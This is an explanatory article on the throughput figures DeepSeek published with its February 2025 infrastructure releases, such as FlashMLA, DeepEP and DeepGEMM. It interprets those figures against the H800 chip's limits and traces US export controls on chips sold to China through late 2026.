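# Throughput figures from DeepSeek's open-source infrastructure releases of February 2025

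## The February 2025 releases, the H800 chip and the export rules

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial intelligence company that develops large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots, and publishes them for others to download. Its general model DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 became widely known around the start of 2025, partly because DeepSeek had trained V3 on only 2,048 graphics processors (GPUs), when the largest AI companies ran clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands. In the last week of February 2025, the company published much of the software it uses to train and serve the two models, along with measured speeds for several of the parts.

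The GPUs were H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China to stay within US export limits. The speeds have therefore become evidence in a dispute about those limits. Interpreting them correctly requires knowing how a language model uses the hardware, the H800's maximum performance, and the export rules that shaped its design.

### The release calendar

DeepSeek (2025) announced that it would release five repositories (public code collections) in the week of 24 February, one a day, all containing software already used in its online service. It released more than one item on each of the fourth and fifth days, and published a description of the online service on 1 March.

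| Date (2025) | Release | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | FlashMLA | Computes attention on a single GPU while a model generates text |
| 25 February | DeepEP | Moves data between GPUs that hold different parts of a model |
| 26 February | DeepGEMM | Multiplies matrices in FP8, a compact 8-bit number format |
| 27 February | DualPipe, EPLB, profiling data | Overlaps computing with communication in training; balances load across GPUs; records how well the overlap works |
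| 28 February | 3FS, Smallpond | Stores and reads data across many servers; processes data on top of that file system |
| 1 March | V3/R1 inference system overview | Describes the online service, with production figures |

The figures in the list measure different things. FlashMLA has a memory rate of 3000 GB/s and an arithmetic rate of 580 TFLOPS (trillions of floating-point operations per second). The 3FS figure, 6.6 TiB/s (about 7.3 TB/s), is for a whole storage cluster, while the online service's figures are in tokens per second for each server. The list gives no speed for DeepEP or the items of 27 February.

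### Tokens, caches and experts

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It chooses the next token using attention, a calculation that weighs the current token against the earlier ones. Attention needs two lists of numbers for every earlier token, a key and a value, which the model keeps in memory (the KV cache) to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache grows with the length of the conversation. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, gives its size as about 70 KB per token for V3, against 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. V3's cache is smaller because multi-head latent attention (MLA) compresses the keys and values into one shorter list. Even so, a conversation of 100,000 tokens uses about 7 GB of GPU memory.

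V3 is also a mixture of experts. Most of its 671 billion parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are in many sub-networks called experts. In a given layer, each token passes through one expert shared by all tokens and eight of 256 others, so only 37 billion parameters are used for each token. This saves a great deal of arithmetic but requires communication, because the experts are on different GPUs and every token has to be sent to its experts and back.

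Serving a request has two phases. In prefill, the model processes all the input tokens, often thousands, in parallel. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time. DeepSeek runs the two phases on separate groups of GPUs.

### How to read a throughput figure

A measured speed becomes informative when compared with the maximum speed the hardware could deliver. Utilization is the measured speed divided by that maximum. Choosing the right maximum is difficult because a GPU has several, and the relevant one is set by whichever resource runs out first.

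If part of a model has 500 million weights in BF16, a two-byte number format, those weights take up 1 GB. An H800 reads its memory at up to 3.35 TB/s and performs up to 989 trillion BF16 operations per second (989 TFLOPS). To process one token, it reads all the weights, which takes 0.3 milliseconds, and does one multiplication and one addition per weight, which takes 0.001 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are idle nearly all the time, so the work is memory-bound, limited by the memory speed of 3.35 TB/s. If the GPU processes 1,000 tokens together, it still reads the weights only once, in 0.3 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes 1 millisecond. The work is then compute-bound, limited by the arithmetic speed of 989 TFLOPS. The work switches from memory-bound to compute-bound at about 295 tokens.

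A program that reached 3 TFLOPS in the one-token case would run at only about 0.3% of the chip's 989 TFLOPS peak, but at 90% of what the memory allows. Decode tends towards this case. Zhao and colleagues explain that the KV cache avoids much of the arithmetic, but the remaining work is multiplying a matrix by a single vector, which takes very few operations for each byte read. Prefill is usually compute-bound because it processes many tokens at once.

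DeepGEMM's calculated utilization depends heavily on which peak rate is used for the chip. DeepSeek reported a speed of up to 1350 TFLOPS in FP8, which is 68% of the H800's FP8 peak of 1,979 TFLOPS. The BF16 peak is half as high, so using it by mistake would give an impossible 137%. The opposite mistake is also easy to make, because Nvidia's data sheets print a figure twice the FP8 peak, which applies only if half the weights are zeros in a fixed pattern. Using that figure would give 34%. DeepSeek's "up to" refers to the best matrix size, so even the 68% is a peak and a poor guide to the average over a working day.

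### The H800 and the H100

In the form that goes into eight-GPU servers, the two chips compare as follows. The arithmetic rates are for ordinary, dense matrices.

| | H100 | H800 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 arithmetic | 989 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS |
| FP8 arithmetic | 1,979 TFLOPS | 1,979 TFLOPS |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.35 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| NVLink, both directions together | 900 GB/s | 400 GB/s |
| FP64 arithmetic | full | reduced |

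FP64, the 64-bit format used in scientific simulation, is hardly used in language models. The reduction that mattered to DeepSeek was in the bandwidth of NVLink, which connects the GPUs inside one server, or node. NVLink's 400 GB/s is the total for both directions, so data can move at no more than 200 GB/s in each. Data travels between nodes over InfiniBand, a fast network whose speeds are given in bits. A 400 Gbit/s card carries 50 GB/s. Each of DeepSeek's nodes has eight of these cards, one per GPU, which Zhao and colleagues describe as partial compensation for the slower NVLink. DeepEP and DualPipe are software designed to serve the same purpose.

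A program that runs on one GPU, such as FlashMLA or DeepGEMM, therefore has the same performance limits on an H800 as on an H100. The export rules affected data transfer between chips.

### How the rules made the H800 and then ended its sale

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses sensitive exports. Under its rule of 7 October 2022, a chip needed a license for China only if it met both a performance threshold and a transfer-rate threshold, and BIS would normally refuse the license. The performance threshold was 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. The transfer-rate threshold was a total of 600 GB/s or more to other chips, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022).

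The H100 met both thresholds. Nvidia could have lowered either value, and it chose the transfer rate. The H800's NVLink ran at 400 GB/s, which was under the transfer-rate threshold, while its arithmetic performance, roughly 15,800 on the BIS scale, was still more than three times the performance threshold. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* also reports a limit on supercomputers above 100 petaflops of FP64 within a given volume, which probably explains why the H800's FP64 performance was cut.

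BIS closed the gap a year later. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the rule of 17 October 2023 dropped the transfer-rate test, around which Nvidia had designed its chips for China. BIS had concluded that such chips could offer "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Under the new rule, the controls depended on total performance, performance per unit of chip area, and whether the maker designed or marketed the chip for data centers. Nvidia (2023) listed the H800 among the products that now needed a license.

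The rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023, but the government told Nvidia on 23 October that it applied to the H800 at once, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). The first rule's chip controls had begun on 21 October 2022, so a chip of this design was legal to sell to China for about a year. That is a long time by the standards of the Bureau of Industry and Security, which defended the haste of the first rule in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) on the grounds that even a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and supercomputer parts. DeepSeek published its software sixteen months after legal sales of the H800 to China ended.

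### The rules in late 2026

The US has since loosened its policy on chip exports but tightened it on remote access to chips. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a successor to the H100 with faster memory, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into force on 15 January. For chips with a performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, BIS now reviews license applications case by case instead of presuming it will refuse them.

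The procedure requires a laboratory in the United States to test the chips and the exporter to show that American customers will not have to wait. It also limits a product's shipments to China to half of its shipments to US users. This limit seems to rule out a repeat of the H800 under the procedure, since a chip made only for China has no US shipments.

By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to a congressional report covered in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Approved chips also need Chinese import licenses before they can be delivered. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that China admitted the first chips in August, for ByteDance and Tencent,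 with most of each company's allowance to remain outside the mainland. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026), Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H100-generation chips to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them. The trade has therefore halted, although American licenses are still available in principle.

The newest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, deals with Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million units of total performance to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That corresponds to about 760 H800s, well under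 half the number DeepSeek used to train V3. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a license. The day after the rule took effect, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that no further chip restrictions were necessary.

### A limit on numbers

The H800's specification shows how the rules affected a single chip, but not how many chips DeepSeek could use. Zhao and colleagues write that the network they designed for training V3 could in theory connect 16,384 GPUs, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" DeepSeek deployed just over two thousand, about an eighth. They do not name the regulations, and the figure covers one training cluster, not everything DeepSeek owned. Still, this is DeepSeek's own statement that controls limited the number of its chips as well as the speed of their connections. DeepSeek's founder Liang Wenfeng, who co-wrote the paper, had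 told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and never money.

### Two readings of DeepSeek's efficiency

DeepSeek's results can be read as showing that the controls failed, or that they pushed Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure at the Computex trade fair in May 2025 and argued that they had given Chinese companies the energy and state support to develop faster. Huang was speaking of the Chinese chip market as a whole, and Nvidia had sales to lose. DeepSeek's paper offers some engineering evidence for this reading. Zhao and colleagues credit the joint design of software and hardware with "leveling the playing field for smaller teams", and they trace several features of V3 directly to the limits of the H800. CSET had expected the 2023 rule to increase the pressure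 on Chinese companies to find domestic alternatives, and by August 2026 James was reporting that domestic chips had taken the lead in the Chinese market.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of DeepSeek's American competitor Anthropic, gave the opposing reading in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that training gets cheaper every year for everyone, that companies spend the savings on larger models, and that V3 was an expected point on this falling cost curve. Anyone can adopt V3's methods, and companies with more chips gain more from them. If a technique doubles the work each chip does, a company with 2,000 chips gains the equivalent of another 2,000, and a company with 100,000 gains another 100,000. Amodei expected the most capable systems to need millions of chips, and concluded that export controls would decide whether China could build them. In *The Rise of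 DeepSeek*, published the same month, Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND argued that controls work with a delay. If so, a model trained on chips from before the 2023 tightening is a poor test of the effects of that tightening.

The two sides mostly accept the same measurements. They disagree about whether additional chips still help once the software is good, and whether results from hardware that DeepSeek could buy legally are evidence about the effects of a ban. They also disagree about how far the methods carry over to unrestricted hardware. A smaller KV cache or faster FP8 arithmetic helps the owner of an H100 as much as the owner of an H800, but a technique for coping with the H800's 400 GB/s link is less useful on the H100, which has 900 GB/s.

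## FlashMLA: attention on a single GPU

FlashMLA is a kernel, a program that runs one operation on a GPU, and it computes attention during decode. DeepSeek's documentation for the release, *FlashMLA* (Li, 2025), gives its speed as 3000 GB/s in a "memory-bound configuration" and 580 TFLOPS in a "computation-bound configuration". These figures come from different tests, and the design of MLA explains why one kernel needs both.

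### What MLA stores and what the kernel does

Attention runs in parallel heads, each of which compares the current token with earlier ones in its own way. V3 has 128 heads in every layer, and storing separate keys and values for all of them would quickly fill the GPU's memory. MLA uses a learned matrix to compress them into 512 numbers, called the latent vector, which all the heads share. Another 64 numbers encode the token's position. At two bytes each, the 576 numbers take up 1,152 bytes per layer, or 70 KB per token over V3's 61 layers. Llama 3.1 405B shares keys and values only within small groups of heads, so it needs about seven times as much. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B also shares them within groups and needs 328 KB, according to Zhao and colleagues, although it is a much smaller model.

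Decompressing the latent vector into 128 sets of keys and values at every step would waste much of this saving. *AMLA* (Liao, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Huawei, describes a shortcut. A score is the product of a query, a decompression matrix and a latent vector. Multiplying the query by the matrix first gives the same score, and the GPU does this multiplication once per step instead of once per cached token. A similar regrouping lets the GPU decompress the values at the end. All 128 heads can then work directly on the same stored numbers, using all 576 as the key and the first 512 as the value.

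In each layer, the kernel takes the new token's 128 queries and goes through the cache in blocks of 64 tokens. For each block it does the following:

1. It loads the latent vectors from memory.
2. It multiplies the queries by them, which gives a score for each head and cached token.
3. It converts the scores into weights with an exponential function (softmax).
4. It multiplies the weights by the same latent vectors and adds the result to a running output of 512 numbers per head.

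Softmax subtracts the largest score from every score to keep the exponentials from overflowing, but the kernel can't identify the largest score until it reaches the last block. It therefore uses the largest score so far and rescales the output whenever a later block contains a larger one. If the maximum rises from 3 to 5, the kernel multiplies the running output by e^(3−5), or about 0.14. The method comes from FlashAttention, an older series of attention kernels.

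### Operations per byte

DeepSeek's *A Deep-Dive Into the New Flash MLA Kernel*, published in April 2025, derives the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. Let h be the number of query heads on the GPU and s the number of query tokens per request. Normally s is 1. It is higher in speculative decoding, where a cheap predictor guesses the next few tokens and the model checks the guesses together. The key length d_k is 576 and the value length d_v is 512. For each cached token:

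- operations = 2 · h · s · (d_k + d_v)
- bytes read = 2 · d_k
- operations per byte = h · s · (d_k + d_v) / d_k, or about 1.9 · h · s

DeepSeek rounds the last line to 2 · h · s. The ratio is high because all heads share the same stored numbers, and each head uses them twice, as key and as value. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (Zadouri, Strauss and Dao, 2025) puts the ratio at about 1 for standard attention, where each head has its own cache.

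The H800 can perform about 258 operations in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. Its nominal arithmetic peak is about 990 TFLOPS, but DeepSeek found that the chip lowered its clock to about 1,600 MHz under this load, which reduces the peak to about 865 TFLOPS. Dividing that by the memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s gives the 258 figure. By DeepSeek's rounded formula, FlashMLA changes from memory-bound to compute-bound when h · s is about 128.

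If an operator splits V3's attention across eight GPUs, each GPU has 16 heads. The kernel then performs 30 operations per byte, so even at 3000 GB/s it reaches only about 91 TFLOPS. That is 9% of the nominal arithmetic peak, although the kernel is running close to the memory bandwidth limit.

In DeepSeek's own service, each GPU computes all 128 heads for its share of the requests, which gives 242 operations per byte, almost exactly the chip's balance. Reading memory at the full 3.35 TB/s would require 810 TFLOPS, 94% of the throttled peak. DeepSeek calls this case compute-bound, although the unrounded formula puts it just on the memory-bound side. With two query tokens, the ratio is 484 operations per byte, which is clearly compute-bound. Decode is usually memory-bound, but MLA reduces memory traffic so much that arithmetic also becomes a limit.

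FlashMLA could reach both headline figures at once only at 193 operations per byte, which corresponds to about 102 heads. With 128 heads and one query token, reaching 580 TFLOPS requires only 2,400 GB/s of memory bandwidth.

### Utilization and the "eight times" error

The first version of FlashMLA read memory at 3,000 GB/s, 90% of the available 3,350 GB/s, which left little to gain. Its arithmetic throughput of 580 TFLOPS was only fair, at 59% of the nominal 990 TFLOPS and 67% of the throttled 865 TFLOPS.

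Some press coverage gave a very different impression. Wccftech's *China Doesn’t Need “Cutting-Edge” Accelerators To Progress With AI* (2025) reported on the day of the release that 580 TFLOPS was about eight times the industry standard rating, and that 3000 GB/s was almost twice the H800's theoretical peak. The second claim cannot be true, because software cannot read memory faster than the hardware delivers it. ITC.ua (2025) repeated both claims and quoted a post on X with their baselines, an "industry avg" of 73.5 TFLOPS and a memory peak of 1,681 GB/s.

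The memory baseline is easier to trace. Technical City's hardware database entry, *H800 SXM5*, lists exactly 1,681 GB/s. The memory connection is 5,120 bits (640 bytes) wide and runs at 1,313 MHz, which gives that figure with two transfers per clock cycle, but this type of memory makes four. TechPowerUp, another database, lists 3.36 TB/s for a chip with the same memory width and clock speed.

No listed specification matches 73.5 TFLOPS, but the figure is close to the speed of the GPU's general-purpose arithmetic units, called CUDA cores. Technical City lists 59.3 TFLOPS of general floating-point performance for the H800, and TechPowerUp lists 66.9 for its sister chip. FlashMLA does its multiplications on the Tensor Cores, separate units for multiplying matrices, whose peak is 990 TFLOPS. *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 1* (Singh, 2025) probably made a similar mistake. It gave the right memory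 peak but put the arithmetic peak at 260 TFLOPS, near TechPowerUp's 16-bit rate for the CUDA cores, and wrongly claimed that good software could more than double a chip's theoretical maximum.

### The April 2025 rewrite

On 22 April 2025 DeepSeek released a new version of the kernel that reached 660 TFLOPS, which is 67% of the nominal peak and 76% of the throttled peak. DeepSeek reports up to 80% of the throttled peak, perhaps because it measured how busy the Tensor Cores were instead of dividing the achieved speed by the peak speed. Compute-bound workloads ran 5% to 15% faster. Memory-bound workloads ran about 2% slower, which DeepSeek accepted because its service runs with 128 heads.

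The Tensor Cores sat idle while the CUDA cores calculated exponentials and rescaled the output. FlashAttention-3, a 2024 kernel for the H100, had solved this problem for ordinary attention. *FlashAttention-3*, by Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, reports that the kernel's predecessor reached only 35% utilization on the H100. Their conference slides report up to 85% for FlashAttention-3 in BF16. One of its techniques, ping-pong scheduling, keeps two output matrices in progress so that the Tensor Cores can multiply for one while the CUDA cores do the softmax for the other.

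MLA's output matrices are too large to keep two at once in the registers of one of the GPU's processing units (SMs). Registers are the small, fast stores that hold numbers during a calculation, and each SM has 65,536 of them. FlashMLA handles 64 heads at a time, and 64 rows of 512 numbers occupy 32,768 registers. A second matrix would take all the rest and leave no room for other data. In ordinary attention a row usually has about 128 numbers, so two matrices fit easily.

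DeepSeek's solution was to cut the one matrix into a left and a right half of 256 columns each. It gave each half to a different warpgroup, a team of 128 threads, and processed two blocks of cached tokens together:

1. Warpgroup 0 computes the scores for the first block, and warpgroup 1 those for the second.
2. Warpgroup 0 turns its scores into weights and adds the first block's contribution to the left half of the output.
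3. Warpgroup 1 does the same with the second block and the right half, updating the largest score if necessary.
4. The two exchange weights. Warpgroup 1 adds the first block to the right half, and warpgroup 0 adds the second block to the left half, each correcting for any change in the largest score.

Both halves include contributions from both blocks, and the result is mathematically unchanged. Because the two warpgroups are at different stages, one can use the Tensor Cores while the other uses the CUDA cores. DeepSeek calls this alternation "seesaw" scheduling. The new kernel also loads each block in nine pieces and starts multiplying when the first arrives, which hides much of the delay in fetching data.

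### Sparse attention and the B200

The kernels released on 29 September 2025 reduce the amount of computation instead of speeding it up. DeepSeek wrote them for its V3.2 model, which uses sparse attention, meaning each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens. A later version of the documentation, DeepSeek's *FlashMLA* (2025), lists up to 640 TFLOPS for sparse prefill and 410 TFLOPS for sparse decode on the H800.

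The decode figure is 47% of the throttled peak. Memory bandwidth is unlikely to be the cause, because this kernel stores most of the cache in FP8 and reads 656 bytes per token and layer instead of 1,152. With 128 heads, that makes about 425 operations per byte, which is well within the compute-bound range. The kernel still multiplies in BF16, however, so it has to convert the FP8 values first, which probably accounts for part of the loss. The sparse kernel can still be faster in use than the dense one, despite its lower TFLOPS figure, because it processes fewer tokens. If it selects one token in ten, it finishes about six times sooner at 410 TFLOPS than the dense kernel does at 660, not counting the time needed to make the selection.

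DeepSeek also tested the sparse kernels on the B200, a newer Nvidia chip with a BF16 peak of roughly 2,250 TFLOPS. Prefill reached 1450 TFLOPS, about 64% of that peak. Decode reached only 350 TFLOPS, less than on the older H800, but DeepSeek notes it had not really optimized this version yet. Nvidia contributed the code DeepSeek uses for dense prefill on the B200 and reports 1460 TFLOPS for it.

### Tests by others

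Outside tests support DeepSeek's peaks and show how much the speed depends on the workload. *ThunderMLA* (Spector, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the first version, run at Stanford within two weeks of its release on an H100, which has the same limits as the H800 for a program on one GPU. These tests assumed 16 heads per GPU. Liao and colleagues later tested 128 heads with 96 simultaneous requests on a GPU with the same limits. The table compares both sets of results with the nominal peaks of 989 TFLOPS and 3,350 GB/s. The memory rates in the last three rows are calculated from Liao and colleagues' published running times, counting only cache reads.

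| Test | Heads × query tokens | Arithmetic (TFLOPS) | Memory (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spector and colleagues: 1 request, 64,000 cached tokens | 16 × 1 | 42 (4%) | 1,378 (41%) |
| Same: 4 requests of very unequal length | 16 × 4 | 144 (15%) | 1,199 (36%) |
| Same: 132 requests, 4,000 tokens each | 16 × 4 | 333 (34%) | 2,839 (85%) |
| Liao and colleagues: 1,024 tokens each | 128 × 1 | 322 (33%) | 1,330 (40%) |
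| Same: 16,384 tokens each | 128 × 1 | 572 (58%) | 2,370 (71%) |
| Same: 16,384 tokens each | 128 × 2 | 667 (67%) | 1,380 (41%) |

The kernel approaches a hardware limit only with many requests or long ones. In the second row, one request had 45,118 cached tokens and the other three had fewer than 5,000 each, which makes it hard to keep the whole GPU busy. FlashMLA also ran as two separate kernels, and starting each one takes time. Spector and colleagues merged them into one and planned in advance how to divide the work. Their version was 20% to 35% faster on varied workloads, but only 8% faster on the large, even batch, where FlashMLA wasted less time.

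The last row matches DeepSeek's figure of 660 TFLOPS and comes from a competitor, which had no reason to overstate FlashMLA's performance. Huawei's own kernel reached 86.8% utilization on its Ascend 910 chip, but the Nvidia GPU finished the same task sooner (1,314 microseconds against 1,427) because its peak throughput is higher.

Results on the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, show how closely FlashMLA fits the H800. The H20 has plenty of memory bandwidth but only 148 TFLOPS of BF16 arithmetic. Dege, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *FlashMLA-ETAP*, note that the matrix instruction works on at least 64 rows, so with 16 heads per GPU, three quarters of the arithmetic is spent on empty rows. This has little effect on speed on an H800, because even with the padding the kernel does only about 121 operations per byte and remains memory-bound. On the H20 it limits utilization to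 25% or less. Dege and colleagues rearranged the multiplication so that cached tokens fill the rows, which made the kernel 2.78 times as fast with 64,000-token contexts. Their version was 5.24 times as fast as FlashAttention-3, which implies that the original FlashMLA was almost twice as fast as FlashAttention-3 at this task.

More recent work changes the number format or the attention method. *SnapMLA* (2026) does about 94% of the multiplication in FP8, at twice the BF16 speed, and keeps only the position numbers in BF16. This raises the effective peak of a 148-TFLOPS chip to about 280 TFLOPS, and the measured speed comes close to that. Zadouri and colleagues split the latent vector in two, so each head reads half of it and does about half the arithmetic. Their kernel was about 20% faster than FlashMLA's version of 28 March 2025 with one query token, and more than twice as fast with two,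 but that version predates the seesaw rewrite. A model has to be trained with the new design to benefit, and the team had shown equal quality only in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters.

### DeepGEMM

Most of a model's remaining arithmetic on each GPU is ordinary matrix multiplication, which DeepSeek handles with DeepGEMM. The February release reached up to 1,350 TFLOPS in FP8, and on 18 April 2025 DeepSeek announced up to 1,550 TFLOPS on the H800. These speeds are 68% and 78% of the nominal peak. If the chip lowers its clock as much as it does under FlashMLA, the attainable peak is about 1,730 TFLOPS, and the speeds are 78% and 90% of that peak.

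## DeepEP and DualPipe: traffic between GPUs

FlashMLA and DeepGEMM each run on one GPU, but V3 is too large to fit on one. For training, DeepSeek spread the 256 experts in each of the model's 58 expert layers over 64 GPUs in eight nodes, four experts to a GPU. At each of these layers, every GPU therefore sends its tokens to their experts (dispatch), then collects and sums the results (combine). DeepEP is DeepSeek's library for both operations, and DualPipe is a training schedule that overlaps them with computation.

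Each token is represented by a list of 7,168 numbers. DeepSeek sends it out in FP8, which takes 7 KB, and brings each result back in BF16, which takes 14 KB. With a separate copy for each of the eight experts, the total is 172 KB per token per layer, or about 10 MB per token for one pass through the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the ratio of computation to communication at roughly 1:1, so without countermeasures the GPUs would spend about half their time waiting for data.

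### Sending each token to at most four nodes

The H800's reduced-bandwidth NVLink, which connects GPUs within a node, achieves about 160 GB/s of its nominal 200 GB/s in each direction. That is about 3.2 times the 50 GB/s of the InfiniBand card that connects each GPU to other nodes. On an H100, the nominal ratio is nine.

DeepSeek designed V3's choice of experts around these speeds. It divides the experts of a layer into eight groups of 32 and puts one group on each node. Each token then goes through the following steps:

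1. The model scores all 256 experts for the token and gives each node the sum of its two highest scores.
2. It keeps the four nodes with the highest sums and picks the token's eight experts from them.
3. The token's GPU sends one copy over InfiniBand to each chosen node, always to the GPU in the same position there. GPU 3 of one node sends only to GPU 3 of another, which limits the number of connections each card has to handle, as Finn explains in *Anatomy of a high-performance EP kernel*.
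4. The receiving GPU forwards the token over NVLink to the GPUs that hold the chosen experts.

Combine runs in reverse. It first adds up the results inside each node, so only one list of numbers per node has to go back over InfiniBand.

Zhao and colleagues measure the saving in units of t, the time it takes to send one token over InfiniBand. Sending a token to eight experts on eight different nodes would take 8t, and the four-node limit caps the time at 4t. The average saving is smaller, because eight experts picked at random would fall on about 5.3 nodes. The limit also means that a token cannot always go to the eight experts with the highest scores.

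With eight experts on four nodes, each copy that arrives over InfiniBand needs two NVLink transfers on average. NVLink can complete 3.2 transfers in the time InfiniBand takes to deliver one copy, so InfiniBand limits throughput. The DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report calculates that V3 could use up to 13 experts per token with the same communication overhead. For this traffic, the faster NVLink of an H100 would bring little benefit unless the InfiniBand cards were faster too.

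The slower NVLink mattered more for other design choices. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism in training. This method splits each matrix multiplication over several GPUs and is inefficient without a fast link between them. DeepSeek also tried to shrink the combine traffic with a logarithmic 8-bit format that was more accurate than FP8. Converting the numbers could add 50% to 100% overhead to communication, so DeepSeek did not adopt the format.

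### DeepEP's speeds in training and prefill

DeepEP contains two sets of kernels. The "normal" kernels are for training and prefill, where each GPU has thousands of tokens to send. The GPUs first exchange counts of the tokens they will send, so each can reserve exactly the memory it needs. DeepSeek tested these kernels on H800s with V3's training settings: 4,096 tokens per batch, each token sent to eight experts on at most four nodes, with FP8 for dispatch and BF16 for combine. The table gives the rates from a mid-2025 version of the documentation, *DeepEP* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025).

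| GPUs | Link | Dispatch (GB/s) | Combine (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (one node) | NVLink | 153 | 158 |
| 16 (two nodes) | InfiniBand | 43 | 43 |
| 32 (four nodes) | InfiniBand | 58 | 57 |
| 64 (eight nodes) | InfiniBand | 51 | 50 |

The NVLink rates are 96% and 99% of the 160 GB/s that the link achieves in practice, or 77% and 79% of the nominal 200 GB/s. The InfiniBand rates include April 2025 improvements by Tencent engineers that made the kernels up to 30% faster. If the 32-GPU test gained the full 30%, its February rate was about 45 GB/s.

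The rates of 58 and 57 GB/s exceed the card's 50 GB/s limit because they include data that never leaves the sender's node. The documentation for DeepEP's second version calls its figures "logical bandwidth" for this reason. If the tokens are spread evenly over four nodes, a quarter of the copies stay on the sender's node, so 58 GB/s corresponds to about 44 GB/s through the card. With eight nodes, an eighth of the copies stay there, so 51 GB/s corresponds to about 45 GB/s. Both are just under 90% of the card's limit.

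By the same calculation, the 43 GB/s for two nodes means only about 22 GB/s on the card. NVLink was probably the bottleneck in that test, because eight experts on two nodes require four deliveries per node and NVLink can make only 3.2 in the time available. Nvidia's *Optimizing Communication for Mixture-of-Experts Training with Hybrid Expert Parallel* (2026), which describes a competing library, avoids the confusion by measuring the speeds of the card and the whole operation separately.

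### DeepEP's speeds in decode

In decode, each GPU has few tokens to send, so exchanging token counts first would take up much of the total time. The low-latency kernels skip this exchange. Each GPU reserves a fixed space for every possible sender, which wastes memory but lets the data go out immediately. DeepSeek tested these kernels with 128 tokens per GPU. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reprints DeepSeek's February results next to tests of Huawei's own software on a system of 384 Ascend chips. The table shows dispatch time and then combine time, in microseconds. For Huawei, the first column counts dies, the separate pieces of silicon that make up its chips.

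| GPUs or dies | DeepEP, February 2025 | DeepEP, June 2025 | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 163 / 318 | 77 / 114 | 116 / 118 |
| 32 | 182 / 350 | 155 / 273 | 133 / 146 |
| 64 | 186 / 353 | 173 / 314 | 141 / 150 |
| 256 | 194 / 360 | 194 / 360 | 152 / 149 |

The February kernels sent everything through the InfiniBand cards, even between GPUs in the same node. They reached 39 to 46 GB/s, or 78% to 92% of the card's limit. Since June 2025 the kernels have used NVLink where possible. With eight GPUs, DeepSeek lists up to 127 GB/s as "RDMA bandwidth", although all eight are in one node and can exchange data over NVLink. The advantage shrinks as the number of nodes grows, and at 256 GPUs the published times are the same as before.

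Huawei's combine was 2.4 times as fast as DeepEP's at the largest size. Its system connects all the chips through one fast network, without the H800's sharp drop in speed between nodes. But the comparison used only the February figures, and the June version of DeepEP was faster than Huawei's software within one node. Huawei's dispatch rate also fell from 71 to 54 GB/s as the number of dies grew, a drop that Zuo and colleagues call a scalability bottleneck.

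*NCCL EP* (Goldman, Boker and colleagues, 2026), an independent test by Nvidia, compared DeepEP with a new Nvidia library on H100s, serving a small mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba with each. On eight GPUs, the model produced 811 tokens per second with DeepEP and 755 with Nvidia's library. On 32 GPUs, it produced 617 and 563. Nvidia had no reason to favor DeepEP, so the lead of 7% to 10% is credible. However, the test allowed only 32 requests at a time, a much lighter load than in DeepSeek's own measurements.

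The speed of the network card limits how fast users can receive tokens, however efficient the software is. Zhao and colleagues calculate this limit for a GPU that processes 32 tokens at a time, with nine experts per token including the shared one. Dispatch and combine together move about 6 MB, which takes 121 microseconds at 50 GB/s. The GPU alternates between two such batches, so one layer takes at least 242 microseconds and all 61 layers take 14.8 milliseconds. Even if all the computation fitted into the transfer time, each user could receive at most about 67 tokens per second. Predicting several tokens per step can raise this limit.

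### Processing units spent on communication

Communication also uses part of the GPU. In training, DeepSeek assigned up to 20 of the H800's 132 SMs to it, or about 15%. These SMs forward data between InfiniBand and NVLink, copy it in and out of buffers, add up results and convert number formats, while their Tensor Cores sit almost idle. The remaining 112 SMs have a nominal BF16 peak of about 840 TFLOPS, compared with 989 for all 132. The example code in the first version of DeepEP assigned 24 SMs to communication. In decode, the low-latency kernels leave the InfiniBand transfers to the network cards, so the SMs can compute in the meantime.

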